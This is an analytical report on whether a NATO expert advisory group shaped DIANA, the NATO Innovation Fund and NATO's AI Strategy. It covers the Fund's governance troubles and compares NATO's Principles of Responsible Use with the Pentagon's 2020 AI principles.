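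The NATO 2030 Reflection Group made a similar proposal in late 2020, when it recommended that NATO consider developing a North Atlantic equivalent of DARPA or of the European Defence Fund, through which the European Union pays for joint defence research. It also suggested an advisory group on small and medium-sized companies to support the new body. The Advisory Group was not the first to call publicly for a NATO version of DARPA, but DARPA is so well known that both groups could have had the idea independently. The Reflection Group's ten recommendations on EDTs did not include a bank or a venture fund, so the Advisory Group has a better claim to that idea.

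People who took part in the work give the group some credit, but most of that credit comes from the group itself. In its second report, the Advisory Group wrote that it had "advocated the creation of a NATO-wide innovation accelerator network", which NATO then incorporated into DIANA. It also described "significant work" on DIANA's charter and said it had helped officials to "formulate and structure" the Fund. NATO published the report, and the officials concerned would presumably have objected to anything plainly untrue. The group also reported informal feedback that the pace and impact of its work with NATO were unprecedented, but did not say who gave it.

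Van Weel's interview is better evidence because he was not a member of the group. He said NATO was feeding the group's recommendations into deliberations on how to work with innovators. He described these deliberations as "ongoing", which again suggests that the group contributed to a plan but did not start it.

NATO had other help as well. Lars Frølund, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a special adviser at headquarters until June 2022, tasked with establishing both bodies, according to Fundación Rafael del Pino's *Lars Frolund*. Veronika Bartakova, a member of NATO's staff, led the setting up of the Fund and had been involved since "the early concept stage", according to her biography, NATO Innovation Fund's *Veronika Bartakova*. Neither biography mentions the Advisory Group, but biographies this short rarely mention other contributors.

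On this evidence, NATO would probably have created some programme for start-ups without the group. The group more likely influenced the design, particularly DIANA's charter and the idea that NATO countries should buy shares in companies as well as give them grants. The extent of its influence cannot be measured without the drafts.

### Did NATO follow the detailed advice?

The group's second report goes into far more detail on how to run the two bodies. It recommended that the Fund be wholly separate from DIANA and free to invest in companies that had not been through the accelerator. Allies kept the two separate. This protects the Fund from having to rescue DIANA's weaker companies, but a company can also do well in DIANA and still get no money from the Fund.

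The group also wanted DIANA to tolerate risk and be free to set its own procedures. DIANA's charter covers its legal powers, finances and governance, but NATO's published summary does not show how much freedom the charter grants. Fiona Murray, an associate dean at MIT who was then the Fund's vice chair, told Sifted that the Fund's partners made investment decisions independently of the board. But an anonymous person close to the Fund said that most countries were trying to force it to invest at home. An investor in the Fund, also anonymous, gave a milder account of governments trying to reconcile their interests.

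Some pressure of this kind is hard to avoid, because ministers have to tell taxpayers what they are getting for their money. When Canada joined, its government promised capital for Canadian companies and skilled jobs. The results so far are uneven, with five British and three German companies among the ten in Tech.eu's undated portfolio list, *NATO Innovation Fund*. That might reflect where the best companies are, but it will not satisfy every government that has paid in.

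The group proposed a database of trusted investors to help start-ups raise further money. A start-up short of cash may accept an investor with links to a hostile state, and a list of vetted alternatives makes this less likely. NATO's current overview does not mention such a database, but it describes DIANA only briefly.

The group's advice on "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return, fared better. The Fund has a planned life of 15 years, while ten is more common in venture capital. The longer life suits products such as new materials, which take a long time to develop. The group also saw a way for the Fund to become "evergreen", reinvesting its earnings and supporting itself indefinitely. A 15-year fund is not evergreen, but there may be more sub-funds, since Canada's government calls the one it joined the "first".

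The recommendation to align the Fund with ethical investing, meant to keep ESG funds interested, soon looked dated. By 2022 Sifted was reporting that even ESG funds were investing in defence companies, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Fund now describes its purpose as strengthening "Allied defence, deterrence, and economic resilience", which reflects little of the group's broader ambition to reduce global insecurity.

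Finally, the group advised against judging the Fund by profit alone. The Fund's agreement with its investors sets three goals: commercial returns, support for countries with less developed start-up markets, and military capabilities for the Alliance. These can conflict, since the company with the best commercial prospects may be in London while another country needs the investment more and the armed forces urgently want a different technology. The group preferred strategic criteria to profit, but gave no guidance on choosing between strategic aims. According to a source with direct knowledge of the Fund, its partners and board struggled to agree on which technologies to support and how to divide the money between start-ups and other funds.

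### Departures and a disputed chairman

Four of the Fund's five founding partners left between July 2024 and August 2025. Sraders and Pratty (2025), in *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two*, reported the fourth departure and the arrival of replacements from BMW and a Dutch venture capital firm. Sifted later reported that one of the departing partners took legal action over pay. Murray attributed the turnover to quickly hiring five people who had never worked together. A person close to the Fund blamed the appointment process, in which partners did not choose each other. These explanations can both be true, and the process was partly a result of needing so many governments to agree.

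Critics also saw a potential conflict of interest involving the Fund's first chairman, the German investor Klaus Hommels. He had founded and held a stake in Lakestar, a venture capital firm that, like the Fund, had invested in Isar Aerospace and ARX Robotics. Lakestar was also reportedly raising its own defence fund. Sifted did not report any deal that Hommels had steered, and one person in the business pointed out that there are few European rocket companies to invest in. The Fund called suggestions of improper influence by board members "categorically and demonstrably false", and Murray said the board had managed both actual and perceived conflicts.

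Hommels stepped down as chair in September 2025 and Murray replaced him (Sraders and Pratty, 2025, *Nato Innovation Fund chair Klaus Hommels steps down following criticism*). Hommels became head of a new council advising the Fund on geopolitics and strategy. The council's members include NATO's Deputy Secretary General and the head of Allied Command Transformation (NATO Innovation Fund, 2025), so the Fund now has senior advisers of its own.

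The Advisory Group foresaw some of the Fund's difficulties, such as pressure for quick profits, but its second report does not discuss conflicts of interest or governments pushing for investment in their own countries. Still, the Group's members were advising on something new, and Murray has described the Fund's early years as a period of learning.

Murray now wants the Fund to concentrate on technology that Allied forces can use. In March 2026 the Fund appointed Ari Kristinn Jónsson, a board member, to the new post of president. He was to help its companies win more business and help the Fund better understand what Allies need (Lunden, 2026, *NATO Innovation Fund appoints a president, Ari Kristinn Jónsson*). The group had suggested counting contracts as one measure of the Fund's success. In mid-2026 the headline figures on the Fund's website covered investments, co-investment and more than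 100 "adoption campaigns", but not contracts.

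## Did the group shape NATO's AI Strategy and its Principles of Responsible Use?

The group probably had little influence on the wording of NATO's AI Strategy or its Principles of Responsible Use. It urged NATO to adopt ethical principles, and in October 2021 NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI. But five of the six closely follow principles that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020, five months before the group existed. The group may have had more effect on NATO's decision to publish its principles and on its plans for working with civilian companies.

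### What the group said about AI

At its first meeting with the Innovation Board, in September 2020, the group stressed that NATO needed strong ethical principles. NATO's account of the meeting doesn't describe those principles, and it connects the experts' advice only with data and quantum technologies. The group's first annual report went further, and AI and machine learning were one of its five technology domains. The group asked NATO to publish principles of responsible use, because civilian innovators were wary of defence money and NATO needed their trust.

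Several members knew the subject well. According to the biographies in the group's second annual report, Bonefeld-Dahl had worked on the European Commission's high-level group on AI, and Angelova had helped develop Bulgaria's AI strategy in 2020. Noorma sat on an expert committee on autonomous weapons at the IEEE, an international association of engineers.

Little of this knowledge appears in the second report. The group wanted DIANA to connect companies with test centres for "testing, evaluation and verification", and NATO to employ people who could follow the ethics of new technology. It also thought a more diverse staff would be better at judging responsible use. But it did not discuss how much control people should keep over an AI system, which tests a system should pass before anyone uses it, or what operators should do when it goes wrong.

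The group's advice to tolerate failure makes sense for an office that funds start-ups. It is less suitable for a unit deciding whether to trust targeting software, and the group did not distinguish between the two cases.

### The strategy and its six principles

Defence ministers endorsed the AI Strategy on 21 October 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out that only a summary of the strategy was public. NATO's four aims in the summary are to lead by example in the responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption while keeping Allied systems compatible, protect Allied AI technology, and guard against malicious use by others.

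The principles cover every kind of AI, from personnel software to weapons, and every stage from development to use:

- **Lawfulness:** Allies and NATO must develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** People must use appropriate judgment and care, and it must be clear which humans are responsible.
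- **Explainability and traceability:** AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national authorities must have ways to verify and assess them.
- **Reliability:** Each application needs explicit, well-defined uses, and testing for safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governability:** People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to act when a system behaves in ways they did not intend.
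- **Bias mitigation:** Developers and users must take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

To illustrate governability, suppose an army uses AI to steer a surveillance drone and identify military vehicles. After heavy snow, which was rare in its training data, the system labels snow-covered tractors as tanks and leaves its patrol route to follow them. To satisfy the principle, the army should have defined the system's intended function beforehand, so that operators can tell when the system has exceeded it. Operators also need a way to notice the problem, such as an alarm when the drone leaves its area, and a way to respond, perhaps by calling the drone back or switching off the software while a pilot flies it by hand.

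Switching a system off is not always safe. A drone may crash on somebody, and shutting down an air defence system leaves the people under it unprotected. NATO's wording allows for this, since it requires "the ability to take steps" and gives disengagement and deactivation only as examples. It does not specify who should take the steps, how quickly, or what should happen if an enemy has jammed the link to the operator.

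The wording on human control is equally open to interpretation. NATO requires "appropriate human-machine interaction", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. An Ally could argue that it is enough for one officer to supervise several weapons, with the power to stop them.

### Where the wording came from

The five American principles came from recommendations made in October 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The full text is in *A Closer Look*, by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office that coordinated work on the principles. The Associated Press reported their adoption on 24 February 2020, in Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

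| US Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Responsibility and accountability: the same phrase | Adds accountability |
| Equitable: "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | Bias mitigation: "proactive steps" against "any unintended bias" | Adds data sets |
| Traceable: staff have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology | Explainability and traceability: applications are "appropriately understandable" | Moves the requirement from the staff to the application |
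| Reliable: "explicit, well-defined uses" | Reliability: "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Adds certification procedures |
| Governable: "ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Governability: the same phrase | Adds human-machine interaction |
| No separate principle | Lawfulness | New |

The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, so outside experts did in a sense help to write NATO's principles, though they did so as advisers to the Pentagon.

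NATO's version is weaker than the Pentagon's in places. The Pentagon requires "auditable" methods, but NATO left that word out. The Pentagon also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, while NATO asks only for steps of that kind. But NATO added a separate principle on law. This may owe something to France, whose military AI strategy had three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the responsibility of human commanders. Hill (2020), in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, described the French and American policies in April 2020, two months after leaving his post as NATO's legal adviser. NATO had no agreed policy then, but he thought its existing work on EDTs might lead to common principles on law, human involvement and accountability.

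NATO's staff were working from national texts by the autumn. In November 2020 the alliance's magazine, *NATO Review*, published an article on AI by the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit (NATO, 2020). The author used governability as an example of a national principle and described it in almost exactly the American words. The article presented such principles, along with eleven that governments had agreed at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as a baseline for further consultations among Allies.

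Following RAND, an American think tank, the same article sorted military AI into three types to take account of how much harm a failure could do. "Enterprise" AI handles tasks such as finance and personnel, "mission support" AI helps with logistics or intelligence, and "operational" AI includes the software that controls unmanned vehicles. The three types reappear in the AI Strategy a year later, which suggests that the staff's work directly influenced it. A second *NATO Review* article, listed by the NATO Library, dates from 25 October 2021, too late to have influenced the strategy.

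Ministers had also committed to principles before the group's first report came out. In February 2021 they endorsed "Foster and Protect", NATO's general strategy on EDTs, which was meant to help Allies develop and adopt new technology and to protect it from rivals. NATO described this work as "underpinned by robust principles of responsible use". In his interview of 4 March, van Weel also told C4ISRNET that he expected the AI strategy by the summer and that it would give guidance on responsible use. That plan is very unlikely to have come from the group's report, which was published the same week.

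### What part did the group play?

The group could still have had some influence earlier. It had raised ethical principles in September 2020, and its secretariat was in the Innovation Unit, where a staff member wrote the November article. Conversations about AI would have been easy to arrange and might have left no public record.

But nobody involved seems to have published an account of them. The article does not mention the group. In its summary of the strategy, NATO attributes the principles to "Allied approaches" and work in international forums. In 2021, while NATO was finishing the strategy, Geoană also appeared on a panel with the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's ambassador to Washington. NATO reported that he spoke of cooperation with both organisations.

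The group's second report is perhaps the most telling evidence. In it, the experts claimed a part in DIANA, the Fund and the staffing policy. They welcomed the endorsement of the AI Strategy as a sign of NATO's ambition, but claimed no part in the strategy. Since they recorded their other contributions, they would probably have mentioned this one.

The best case for the group's influence concerns why NATO published the principles. Van Weel introduced the strategy at a Washington think tank in December 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he admitted that "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot", and said the strategy should help to "bridge a gap of distrust". This is close to the group's argument about wary innovators. But van Weel had heard the same distrust himself on public panels, and the Pentagon had already shown that a military organisation could publish such principles.

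The strategy also contains plans that fit the group's advice well and have no counterpart in the American principles. NATO promised "significant cooperation" with companies and universities, and regular high-level talks with technology firms. It defined the private sector to include start-ups and venture capital funds. It expected national AI test centres to work under DIANA, and van Weel wanted them located alongside universities. The group is more likely to have influenced these plans than the principles.

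### The Review Board and its certification standard

In December 2021 van Weel said that principles "need to be verifiable as well". In October 2022 defence ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into standards and practical tools. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. So NATO gave the detailed work on responsible AI to this board, with its own outside experts, in the same month that the second Advisory Group first met.

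The Board's first task was to develop a certification standard, which the terms published by NATO (2022) describe as a "process standard". Such a standard usually sets out how a team should work, for example what it must document and when it must test, rather than a score the finished product must reach. That makes sense for a standard meant to cover both personnel software and drones, but a team can follow every step and still produce a system that performs badly.

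The standard would be compulsory for NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies, and optional for Allies. Project leaders within NATO would periodically assess their own work against the principles. Self-assessment takes few resources and makes people think about problems early, but project leaders have an interest in seeing their projects go ahead. Ministers also told the Board not to create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

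When the Board first met, in February 2023, NATO said the standard was due by the end of that year. Fifteen months later, Nguyen (2024), a member of NATO's staff, gave a public presentation titled *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*. The slides described the Board's task of producing standards but listed no finished one. The main challenges they listed included that AI was "still a black box" and that technology was developing faster than the rules.

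NATO does not appear to have announced the standard since. Its overview of innovation work, updated on 30 November 2026, still presents the Board as the focal point for responsible AI. The timeline there shows that work on the standard began in February 2023 but lists no completion. NATO keeps many technical documents to itself, so the Board may have issued the standard internally. But an unpublished standard would do little to win the trust of companies and the public, which was one of its purposes.

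### The 2024 revision

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. ChatGPT had been released since the first strategy, and NATO now wanted to use generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, "as soon as possible" where suitable. As in 2021, NATO published only a summary, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the summary contained few details.

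The six principles stayed the same, although changes in the technology had made one of them, reliability, harder to apply. It requires well-defined uses, with tests for each, which suits software that only recognises vehicles in photographs. The newer models are useful because they can do many different things, including some that nobody tested. An armed force could address this by approving a model for one purpose at a time, such as summarising maintenance reports, but it would then have to stop staff from using it for anything else.

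NATO was more open about safety this time. In the summary, it called the safety concerns about newer AI "significant, particularly for military use", and asked who is accountable when people and machines work as a team. It also saw problems in using products built for the civilian market in military settings. It wanted Allied test facilities, including those in DIANA's network, to be able to determine whether an application was safe and in line with the principles. But nearly three years after adopting the principles, it said it still needed to find out which testers and certification services existed.

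There is no sign that the second Advisory Group, whose listed contributions were to other strategies, helped with the revision.

### How far do the principles bind Allies?

Allies committed to the principles in 2021, but NATO calls them a "baseline" and says they do not replace existing national or international obligations. The published texts set no penalty for an Ally that ignores the principles, and the Review Board can only advise that Ally. Words such as "appropriate" also give each government considerable discretion in applying them.

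Before NATO wrote its own principles, Hill warned that Allies used much of the same vocabulary about military AI without necessarily agreeing on how to apply it. His example was data, where Allies had no common approach to who owns it and who may share it. Similarly, two Allies could both accept "appropriate human-machine interaction" even if one required an officer to approve every target and the other allowed a system to choose targets under supervision. In a joint operation, the first might refuse to act on the second's targeting data.

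He also saw a problem particular to NATO. AI could speed up military decisions so much that Allies felt those decisions were escaping the political control of the North Atlantic Council, where governments have to agree. The principles require human responsibility but do not explain how thirty or more governments can exercise it together when there is little time.

NATO officials have answered the charge that the principles are only words. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the alliance had set up the Review Board to keep the principles from remaining theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Van Weel accepted that NATO's standards were not yet worldwide, but argued that thirty countries would make an impact by getting industry to follow them. He has a point, because a company that hopes to sell to several armed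 forces would rather build to one set of rules than to many. But companies can't do so until the certification standard sets out what the rules require in practice.
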